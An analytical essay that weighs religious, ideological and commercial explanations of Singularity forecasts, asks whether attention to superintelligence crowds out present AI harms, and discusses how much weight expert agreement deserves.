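Critics have offered three main explanations of why people believe Singularity forecasts. The forecasts may satisfy religious hopes, belong to an ideology with roots in eugenics, or help AI companies raise money. Each explanation fits some forecasters well and others badly, and a forecast could come true whatever its believers' motives.

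### Salvation by computer

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books about AI with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, found the same three elements in both: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the hope of purified bodies to live in it. His main examples were Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The table adds I. J. Good's argument for comparison:

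| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Good people suffer under evil | Bodies limit learning, then die | Human survival is in doubt |
| What is coming | God's kingdom | A virtual world of immortal minds | Machines far more intelligent than people |
| How people enter it | In glorified bodies | By uploading their minds | No such promise |
| Why it will happen | God has planned it | Evolution and technology lead there | Better machines design better machines |

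Moravec and Kurzweil expect machines to resurrect the dead by simulating them very closely, and Kurzweil has called this work a "spiritual quest". Their forecasts strongly resemble religion, while Good's do so much less. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds that today's technology industry also promises that AI will repair a broken world, extend life and free the mind from the body.

Geraci (2010) also argues, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, that these ideas spread in the West because readers had inherited the religious themes, even if they no longer believed in God. He contrasts this with Japan, where robots had a place in religious life without anyone having to escape from the body. Shinto allows sacred power to exist in man-made objects, and when Japanese factories introduced their first robots, Shinto priests often performed ceremonies for them. The roboticist Masahiro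 Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood.

A comparison of only two cultures can't establish a cause, since Japan and the United States differ in many other ways. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task much sooner than those who had studied in North America did. If a Jewish and Christian heritage were the main reason for expecting powerful AI soon, the North American group should have given the earlier date. The survey didn't cover immortality, so Geraci could still be right about the appeal of uploading.

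The religious explanation works least well for forecasters who expect disaster. Geraci told Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?* that in the ancient texts "God is promising a new world", and these texts encouraged people in hard times. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to hasten the Singularity, but within months he began to worry that a very intelligent machine might not be kind. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they promise no paradise to readers who believe them. The religious explanation could still cover the book as a prophecy of damnation, but if it fits forecasts of both paradise and disaster, it doesn't predict much.

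Geraci doesn't try to judge whether the forecasts are accurate. Maciej Cegłowski, founder of the bookmarking site Pinboard, treated the resemblance to religion as a reason for disbelief in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He asked the audience to imagine strangers in robes arriving with an apparently irrefutable argument that a UFO was about to land. He argued that listeners should suspect a cult even if they couldn't find the mistake. He saw similar warning signs among people worried about superintelligence, such as grandiose talk of saving the whole human future.

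This rule is sensible when nobody can test a claim and only a small, strange group believes it. By 2023, however, many ordinary AI researchers took the danger seriously, and few of them resembled members of a sect. People can also now measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which they couldn't do in 2016.

Cegłowski also objected to the argument directly. In one of his objections, he cited a brilliant roommate who did little except play video games as evidence that great intelligence needn't bring great ambition. That is true of people, but companies train AI agents to keep working until they finish a task, so the roommate is a poor guide to how those agents will behave.

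### TESCREAL and the history of eugenics

The best-known ideological explanation comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to one of the movements they criticise. Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence grew out of a family of related movements. The acronym stands for:

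- Transhumanism, which wants to use technology to enhance human beings.
- Extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to new kinds of minds that spread through space.
- Singularitarianism, the belief that superhuman intelligence is coming fairly soon.
- Rationalism, meaning the community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

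Gebru and Torres trace the values behind this family to British and American eugenics. They think its prejudices about race, class, sex and disability survive among people who build general AI, who then produce systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They say talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps these people avoid accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can devise safety tests for a system when they know its purpose.

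Gebru and Torres link transhumanism to eugenics mainly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. They describe transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, which would improve people through genetic engineering and other technologies rather than by controlling who has children. Critics also point to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom's list of possible existential risks included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intellectually talented people might have more children. Bostrom thought genetic engineering would probably arrive before this mattered.

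This evidence shows that some prominent transhumanists shared ideas with eugenicists, but it is weaker evidence about the forecasts. Huxley also helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, and that doesn't make wildlife conservation a form of eugenics. According to Globaia, which summarises the paper for a general audience, the transhumanist movement dates only from the late 1980s, more than twenty years after Good's article. Good's argument is about machines that design machines, and it doesn't depend on anyone wanting to improve human beings.

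Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, makes a related argument in his 2017 essay *Intelligence: A History*, which describes how people have used claims about intelligence to decide who should rule. Aristotle thought some people were natural slaves because they lacked the capacity to reason for themselves. European colonisers said much the same about the peoples they conquered, and eugenicists used intelligence tests to justify sterilising people by force. Cave suggests that people who have learned to see superior intelligence as a right to rule will naturally fear a machine more intelligent than they are.

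Cave's history helps explain why many readers move so easily from "more intelligent" to "in charge". But a forecaster can believe that a superintelligence would be able to take control without believing it would have a right to, and without ranking people. Most current arguments for an intelligence explosion are about whether AI can do AI research, which researchers can test without assuming a general scale of intelligence.

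The most detailed reply to Gebru and Torres is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan objects that the TESCREAL label covers people who want opposite things, such as Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

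Brennan accepts that the label is useful for pointing out shared assumptions to outsiders, who may need this because people who spend their time with one another stop noticing what they all assume. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that our descendants should spread among the stars. A medieval peasant would likewise notice how much a Republican and a Democrat agree about elections and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres goes from these shared assumptions to treating anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all.

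Globaia's summary answers part of this complaint by noting that many people linked to these movements don't hold all the views, and that many who work on AI don't know about the connection. This makes the thesis fairer but harder to test, because an effective altruist who rejects transhumanism no longer counts as evidence against it. A survey of AI researchers could still test whether people who hold one of the seven beliefs are much more likely to hold the rest. It could also test whether those beliefs are better than technical opinions at predicting when researchers expect superintelligence.

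Brennan also argues that the dispute is mostly about facts. Anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years has a strong reason to worry, even if they care only about the eight billion people alive today. Longtermism would only make the loss seem larger. This argument works well for people who expect the danger soon. It is weaker for someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely and prioritizes it only because trillions of future lives are at stake, though Brennan thinks such people are rare.

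### What superintelligence is worth to an AI company

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who studies technology and culture at University College Cork, argues that AI companies benefit when their leaders warn about the technology they are building. Investors who think a company is making humanity's last invention may stop asking when it will turn a profit. The company's leaders look indispensable because only they seem to understand the danger. Each company can also justify going faster by pointing to a less careful rival.

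A small change in such beliefs could add billions of dollars to a company's value. Suppose investors think that a company will be worth $15 trillion if its AI learns to improve itself, and nothing otherwise. If they give this a 10 percent chance, they should pay up to $1.5 trillion for the company, ignoring the years of waiting. If somebody persuades them that the chance is 11 percent, the company is worth another $150 billion to them. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

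Investors have evidence beyond the forecast. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, whereas O'Sullivan wrote of companies that had yet to show they could support themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that Anthropic had become profitable.

The timing of Anthropic's announcements has raised suspicion. The Miami Herald noted that the company filed its first confidential papers for the share sale on 1 June 2026 and published *When AI builds itself* three days later. In that report, Anthropic warned about self-improving AI and asked the world to keep open the option of a pause. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) similarly links the share sale to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Anthropic had redacted the evidence METR found most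 informative, so investors had to decide whether to buy without seeing it.

Salvaggio calls METR's report "commissioned by Anthropic", which could mislead readers, since METR wasn't paid for it. Most of the essay is a technical argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Salvaggio doubts that rising scores on problems a computer can check reveal much about the rest of research, and compares a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. Copies of one model share training, so without fresh input they may keep amplifying the same ideas.

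Commercial motives help explain why the forecasts moved from internet forums into boardrooms, and which versions of them the public hears most often. They can't explain where the forecasts came from, because Good published his argument fifty years before OpenAI existed, and O'Sullivan himself traces the idea to the 1950s and 1960s. Nor do they explain why so many people with nothing to gain from AI companies believe the forecasts, or why some of the firmest believers want to shut down the companies' main project.

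Companies can also make money by playing danger down. A frightening product may put off customers and attract regulators, so commercial motives explain forecasts of rapid progress much better than warnings of catastrophe. For example, Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus, which is addressed to investors, presents recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan and claims that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Yet he thought the prospectus played down the danger "quite a lot".

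Journalists got the opposite impression. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both readings are reasonable, because the filing is alarming by the standards of other companies but mild compared with the 10 to 25 percent chance of AI destroying humanity that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given elsewhere. It is also poor evidence of a sales pitch, because the law requires companies to disclose serious risks and investors can sue if they don't.

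Critics also disagree about what the companies want from governments. O'Sullivan thinks talk of superintelligence helps them avoid regulation. Others think it helps them obtain rules that large companies can afford to follow but small rivals can't. A company might want either, depending on the law, but an argument that counts both support for regulation and opposition to it as proof of self-interest can't be shown to be wrong.

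The statements that company leaders are willing to sign are more informative. The Future of Life Institute (2025) checked who had endorsed its October 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence. Fifteen staff members of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. The chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai had signed. In July 2026, Amodei did back the call for an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*. These leaders may sincerely think that a ban is a bad idea. But O'Sullivan would also expect this pattern, since a company gives up far less by asking governments to develop ways of slowing AI down than by stopping.

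### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. The center had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed. Its leaders evidently believe that the danger is real and that Anthropic is exploiting it.

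More than 1,000 people signed within a week, from camps that rarely agree. They include Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, and the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt its development. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. So did Rumman Chowdhury, who is well known in AI ethics, and the sceptics Gary Marcus and Thomas Dietterich. Torres signed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist", alongside several people whom the TESCREAL thesis groups together.

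The wording let people sign for opposing reasons. Somebody who thinks self-improving AI is close can object that Anthropic is building it, and somebody who thinks the idea is hype can object that Anthropic profits from it. The signatures are therefore weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is coming, but they show that people on every side of that question distrust Anthropic's motives. Some signers have commercial interests of their own. Verdon, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, all help run companies that work on AI.

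Even the organiser's complaint describes something closer to self-deception than to fraud. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, who fears that Anthropic has persuaded itself that dominating the field serves "the greater good". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, similarly said that people there understand the stakes but believe they must win the race themselves because nobody else will act responsibly, according to City AM.

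Outsiders can hardly tell a sincere belief from a commercial interest when both would lead to the same action. They learn more when the two conflict, and Anthropic's record in such cases is mixed. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, a promise that could have hurt its business. In the same month it lost the US government as a customer because it wouldn't let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

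## Does talk of superintelligence crowd out other concerns about AI?

Talk of superintelligence may have left politicians somewhat less time for AI's present harms, but there is little sign that it makes the public care less about them. Critics argue that a narrow group leads the debate and directs limited attention, money and legislators' time toward remote catastrophes, so people whom AI already harms get less help.

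Talk of superintelligence crowds out another concern only if that concern gets less attention than it would have otherwise. Suppose a parliamentary committee plans to spend all ten days of its AI hearings on discrimination. If it gives four of those days to superintelligence instead, discrimination is being crowded out. If it adds four days because of alarm about superintelligence, discrimination still gets its ten days, though its share of the hearings falls from 100 to 71 percent.

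### Who makes the complaint?

In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* that warnings about the Singularity had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, while developers were building sexism and racism into systems that already affected people at work, at home and in court. In a passage that Boing Boing reproduced, she described the loudest voices on superintelligence as "affluent white men", for whom an artificially intelligent "apex predator" was perhaps the biggest threat.

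In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, applied the complaint to research. They argued that a purely technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate, and that researchers also had to study the people and institutions around an AI system. They wanted this approach for future dangers as well as current ones. They also noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. But technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time, so the cuts don't show that companies moved money from trust and safety to AI safety.

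Similar complaints came from many places in 2026. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that September, after the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In South Africa, Deselaers and Heard (2026), in *Forget future existential threats*, warned that alarm about rogue AI might distract people from AI that deepens misogyny and automates abuse of women. Mohamed (2026), in *Strategic Blindness at UNGA 81*, objected that superintelligence and killer robots had received far more attention at the UN General Assembly than women's rights.

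Other groups have different priorities but don't claim that talk of superintelligence crowds them out. *Women’s Human Rights, Gender Equality and AI*, a July 2026 statement by the Christian communication charity WACC and two networks on gender and the media, doesn't mention superintelligence. It lists biased hiring and credit systems, automation of office jobs held mostly by women, face recognition that is less accurate for women, and deepfakes.

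Much the same is true of organisations from the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" and warns of lasting dependence on foreign systems, some of them trained on poorer countries' own data. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* reports a joint statement by two coalitions, with 45 and 26 member organisations, directed mainly against the power of a few American and Chinese companies. The coalitions want "a South-led AI paradigm" (quoted in Lean, 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*). Nearly all of these groups' grievances would remain even if every warning of extinction disappeared.

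### Does the public care less about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Except for a control group, which saw no headlines, participants read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about AI catastrophes, another only about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another only about benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

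Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. The table gives the effect of the same headlines on ratings of present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

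Distraction would produce negative results, and the only one is the fall of 0.42. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they would expect three or four to pass the usual test of significance by chance alone. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the threshold, and only the rise of 0.18 clearly passed it. The third experiment was larger and didn't reproduce the fall. Its range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 is compatible with a small distraction effect among Americans, but not with one of 0.42. The British participants, who took part only in the second experiment, might have reacted differently.

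People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Warnings of extinction may draw little public attention away from other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns based on these warnings haven't mobilised people for long, and that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

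*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, overstates the experiments by treating them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants could give every risk a high rating, whereas an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. Five headlines are also very different from three years of news. Hoes concluded more cautiously, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

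### Has news coverage shifted?

News coverage of AI used more alarmed language after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) describes a study that used software to identify words that suggest particular ideas, such as danger. The share of language about warnings rose up to threefold, and the share about risky situations rose up to 1.9-fold. Vague references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" also became more common. However, the study counts a warning about deepfakes the same as one about extinction, so it shows a change in tone but not whether the subject changed.

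The best evidence on what news coverage discusses suggests that talk of superintelligence does not crowd out other concerns. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares the risks in news articles with those in academic papers. Journalists gave more prominence than the papers did to tangible harms, including misinformation, misuse and damage to the economy and the environment. Misinformation ranked seventh among the risks in the papers.

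Total news coverage of AI has also grown sharply, according to several studies cited in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). If a newspaper goes from 100 AI stories a year to 300, and the share about superintelligence rises from 5 to 20 percent, the number of other AI stories still rises from 95 to 240.

These studies were finished before September 2026, when Sinha thought the takeover was complete. Sinha also says such a takeover has happened at least once a year since 2023, which suggests that attention returns to other concerns between takeovers. Researchers could check this by counting stories about discrimination or deepfakes in the weeks before and after Coxon's resignation.

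### Have laws and public budgets shifted?

There is very little evidence about the effect on budgets. Lazar and Nelson mention the £100 million that Britain put into a taskforce on advanced AI models in 2023, but nobody seems to have compared such sums with what governments spend on present harms, or shown where the money would have gone instead. Coefficient Giving, a private funder, also supports global health, so its AI grants may have taken more money from bed nets than from research on algorithmic bias. In November 2023, soon after the first big wave of extinction warnings, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI work focused on present harms.

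Laws show no simple trade-off between concern about superintelligence and other concerns about AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models, and also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending both sets of provisions.

Obstacles to laws on present harms often have nothing to do with superintelligence. Bama Athreya's *Put Women at the Center of Global AI Governance* (2026) describes how Elon Musk's company xAI got a court to block a Minnesota law against fake nude images. Athreya also criticises the principles from an American-led G20 meeting on technology this year, which are voluntary and don't address harms. Britain, Australia and Brazil passed or drafted laws on online abuse or discrimination by AI in the years when warnings of extinction were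 loudest.

The international AI summits are the closest thing to a natural experiment on this question, because their organisers first emphasised extreme risks and then largely dropped them. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the British hosts focused on dangers such as bioweapons and loss of control. US Vice President Kamala Harris used the occasion to call for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities (quoted in Brian Chen, *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, 2023). AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* is critical of the summits but notes that Bletchley ended up provoking heated debate about existing harms.

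By the Paris summit of 2025, the emphasis had moved to innovation and economic opportunity, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026). If concern about extinction had kept present harms off the agenda, those harms should then have received much more attention. They received a little more, since the Paris declaration recognised the need to make AI more accessible and reduce digital divides.

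Critics were still unhappy after the New Delhi summit in February 2026, although it recorded 600,000 participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) write in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that sessions on solidarity and societal impact now seemed "fully sidelined". Technology executives attended the main discussions while civil society groups were left out, and the only all-women panel was held in a distant room in the last session of the last day. Attention had shifted from safety to companies and national AI champions.

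### The reverse complaint

People who worry about catastrophe say that attention to present harms crowded out their concerns first. Universities long neglected alignment, and the White House's 2022 Blueprint relied on independent audits and limits on data use to prevent harms such as discrimination, as Wang describes. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* disputes that editorial and other critics who wanted to dismiss the question or defer it to the distant future. Britain's House of Lords later took a position close to *Nature*'s, calling fears for human existence exaggerated but accepting that nobody could rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

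Some people also worry that a broader meaning of "AI safety" lets institutions claim to work on catastrophic risk while doing something else. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes the investor Mike Solana, who called the mixing of existential risk with diversity in AI-generated pictures a "purposeful confusion of terms".

This complaint is no better supported than the original one. People may have neglected catastrophic risk before 2023 simply because AI was weak. Hoes and Gilardi's data could test part of the complaint, since one group read only about present harms, but their article concentrates on whether talk of catastrophic risk distracts from those harms.

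### Measures that serve both

Some measures would help with both kinds of harm. WACC and its partners want outside audits of algorithms, and the AI safety community wants outside evaluators such as METR to examine powerful models. If a law gave auditors access to a model before its release, one team could check whether the model recommends lower credit limits for women, and another could check whether it can break into computer networks.

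Disclosure also helps with both kinds of risk, because a duty to report serious incidents could cover a leak of intimate images as well as an agent that escapes its test environment. Liability is harder to apply to the largest risks. A woman whose face appears in a deepfake can sue, but nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, so courts or regulators would have to penalise companies for near misses.

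Research on existential risk and research on current systems also overlap. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found much work on problems in current systems, such as noisy data, deliberate attacks and lack of monitoring. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that treating AI safety as a matter of existential risk drives away researchers who care about safety but doubt the forecasts. Their search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which brought in many ordinary engineering papers, and they left out forums like LessWrong. The review is therefore better evidence that the methods are useful to both sides than that the AI safety community already works on both kinds of problem.

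The overlap has limits. A ban on nude-image apps wouldn't slow self-improving AI, and the apps that already exist would be unaffected by a pause in training larger models. Even with a shared measure like testing, regulators would still have to decide which dangers companies must test for.

### The European code of practice

European officials and experts faced that decision in 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice tells them how. Early drafts counted violations of fundamental rights among these risks, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*. The third draft, in March 2025, moved them to an optional list. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* names the four risks that stayed compulsory:

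- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

The drafters' reason was that they read the Act as covering only risks that arise from a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that reading, expert help with a bioweapon counts but discrimination does not, because a mediocre model can discriminate as badly as the best one. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replied that this was too narrow, because the Act itself gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations also objected that the draft had downgraded child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Politicians who had negotiated the Act protested as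 well.

They won back part of what they had lost. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that under the final code, companies must consider risks to fundamental rights, public health and society when they list a model's dangers, but only the same four risks require particular attention in every case. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, said Parliament had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. He and other members of Parliament also accused the Commission of allowing last-minute changes that weakened risk assessment and public transparency.

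The code's drafters were closer to the safety debate than the people who protested from outside. *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists nine chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, who has signed most of the prominent warnings about extreme risks. The code is the best evidence for crowding out, because its drafters had both sets of concerns before them and gave one priority. But they could have listed more than four risks. Companies had an interest in a short list, and Benifei said that they had "obtained important concessions". The drafters could also leave discrimination by AI off the compulsory list because the Act has separate rules against it in areas such as hiring.

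## Does the make-up of the debate give a reason to doubt its conclusions?

The make-up of the debate is a reason to give less weight to agreement among its participants, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. Even if everyone who forecast an intelligence explosion were a young male programmer in California, the forecast could still come true. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from, without looking at the evidence for it, is the genetic fallacy.

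The usual example of a well-supported idea with an odd origin is the chemist August Kekulé's ring structure for benzene, which he thought of after dreaming of a snake that swallowed its own tail. His experiments later supported the idea, and the dream doesn't count against that evidence. Even a bad source does little to show that a belief is false, as Klement explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002). A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time, so a belief taken from it may be true even though the person holding it has no good reason to.

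### When does the origin of a belief matter?

The origin of a belief matters when people rely on a source because they can't check the argument themselves. Yudkowsky, whose own forecasts are often criticised for their origins, defends looking at origins in *The Genetic Fallacy*. Nobody can examine every position the chess computer Deep Blue considered before a move, so we trust the move because we know how the program searches. Similarly, a reader who can't tell whether the returns parameter is above 1 has to ask how the experts formed their opinions. A reader who can work through the growth equations depends less on experts but still has to trust somebody's data.

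*The Epistemology of Genealogies* (McBrayer, 2018) uses a car's fuel gauge to illustrate what such an inquiry can find. Suppose the gauge reads "full". If it works, the driver has good evidence that the tank is full. If somebody has cut its wire, the reading isn't evidence that the tank is full or that it is empty. If the factory fitted the float wrongly, so that the needle always shows the opposite of the truth, "full" is evidence of an empty tank.

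Most criticism of who makes Singularity forecasts could at best show that the forecasters' opinions are not evidence either way. Suppose a reader gives an intelligence explosion a 10 percent chance, then learns that a group of experts expects one. If the experts are four times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the reader should move to about 31 percent. If they joined the group because they already held this opinion, the ratio might be only 1.5, which gives about 14 percent. If their opinion is worthless as evidence, the reader should return to 10 percent. Going lower would require a group that is reliably wrong, and the record of AI forecasters is too mixed to show that.

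A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by showing that people would hold it whether or not it was true. Freud, for example, traced belief in God to guilt over the killing of a primal father. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) notes that few scientists take this account seriously, but agrees with Freud that it would undermine religious belief if it were true. Guilt is what the philosopher Guy Kahane calls an "off-track process", one that produces beliefs regardless of the facts.

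People who explain Singularity forecasts as religion, ideology or salesmanship are also making debunking arguments. These arguments work only if the explanation is true and the evidence had little influence on the belief. That is easier to show for somebody who hopes to live forever than for a forecaster like Kokotajlo, who lengthened his timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026 as results came in.

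### Who hears the whole argument?

People convinced by the case for AI risk are more likely to work on the subject and, after a few years, become its experts. Agreement among specialists therefore partly reflects who chose to specialise. In a 2023 essay, the forecaster Nuño Sempere quoted colleagues who compared this with Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full time than argue against it full time, so the arguments can look one-sided even to a fair-minded reader. The colleagues recognised that defenders of evolution have the same advantage over creationists, so the imbalance doesn't show that a view is false.

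The economist Philip Trammell described how this happens in a post that Noosphere89 reproduced in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (2025). People hear a first round of arguments, and only those who find it convincing stay for the next. Suppose 1,000 people chosen at random hear a case with five steps, and 30 percent of those still listening drop out at each step. Only 168 reach the end. Everyone who knows the whole argument accepts it, although five-sixths of the original audience dropped out. Believers can also say truthfully that most people reject any given sceptic's objection, because 70 percent of those who reached the disputed step accepted that step.

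People who find the first step of an argument unconvincing may stop there, whether the argument is good or bad, so the fact that most people who have studied it agree with it is only weak evidence that it is right. One reader replied that the quality of the criticism is evidence too, and that four years of reading critics who missed the main points had made him more worried about AI. But the people who could have written the best criticism may have left at the first step. Another reader compared the process to fraudulent emails with an absurd opening, which drives away anyone careful enough to notice the later problems.

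Researchers can avoid this filter by keeping people in the discussion whatever they think of it. The 2022 forecasting tournament came close to doing this. After months of argument, the superforecasters still thought extinction from AI very unlikely.

Sempere also thought that arguments for AI risk had received far more work than arguments against it. Suppose there are 50 good arguments to find on each side. If full-time researchers find 40 for AI risk and part-time critics find 10 against it, a reader sees four times as many arguments for risk, even though the two sides are equally strong. One respondent to the essay argued that the difference matters less once people have searched for many years, because few important arguments are left to find, but conceded that critics' work had been shallower, more like writing a newspaper column than working on the subject full time.

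Sempere's essay put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 percent and objected mainly to estimates of 70 or 80 percent, so it did not dismiss AI risk, though it is easy to misread that way. He also warned that he was reacting to a worldview he had encountered between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held.

Karnofsky had accepted much of this criticism in *AI Timelines* in 2021, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2060, but acknowledged that no field of experts studied the question. The question draws on AI, neuroscience, economics and history, and no academic department covers them all. Karnofsky didn't want to leave the forecasts to AI researchers either, comparing that to relying on oil or solar companies to forecast climate change.

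He agreed that the discussion was "small, homogeneous and insular", but thought it would be a mistake to wait for a mature field, because it might arrive too late. He also thought publicity was the best way to attract critics who could find the flaws. He added that people who always wait for a consensus will never be among the first to notice an important problem.

Publicity did attract critics, including Thorstad and Naam. Karnofsky's claim that the forecasts had survived scrutiny was weaker, because his organisation had produced many of the reports behind them and commissioned the outside reviews. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside critique, found that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports. Karnofsky's argument against always waiting for a consensus is a good reason to investigate early, but it doesn't make the forecasts more likely to be true.

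### How much is agreement worth?

Even honest, well-informed experts add little to one another's opinions if they make the same mistakes. Suppose n people estimate a quantity. Their errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ (rho), where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average estimate is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For m people with unrelated errors, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

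m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Correlation of errors | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | 1,000 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

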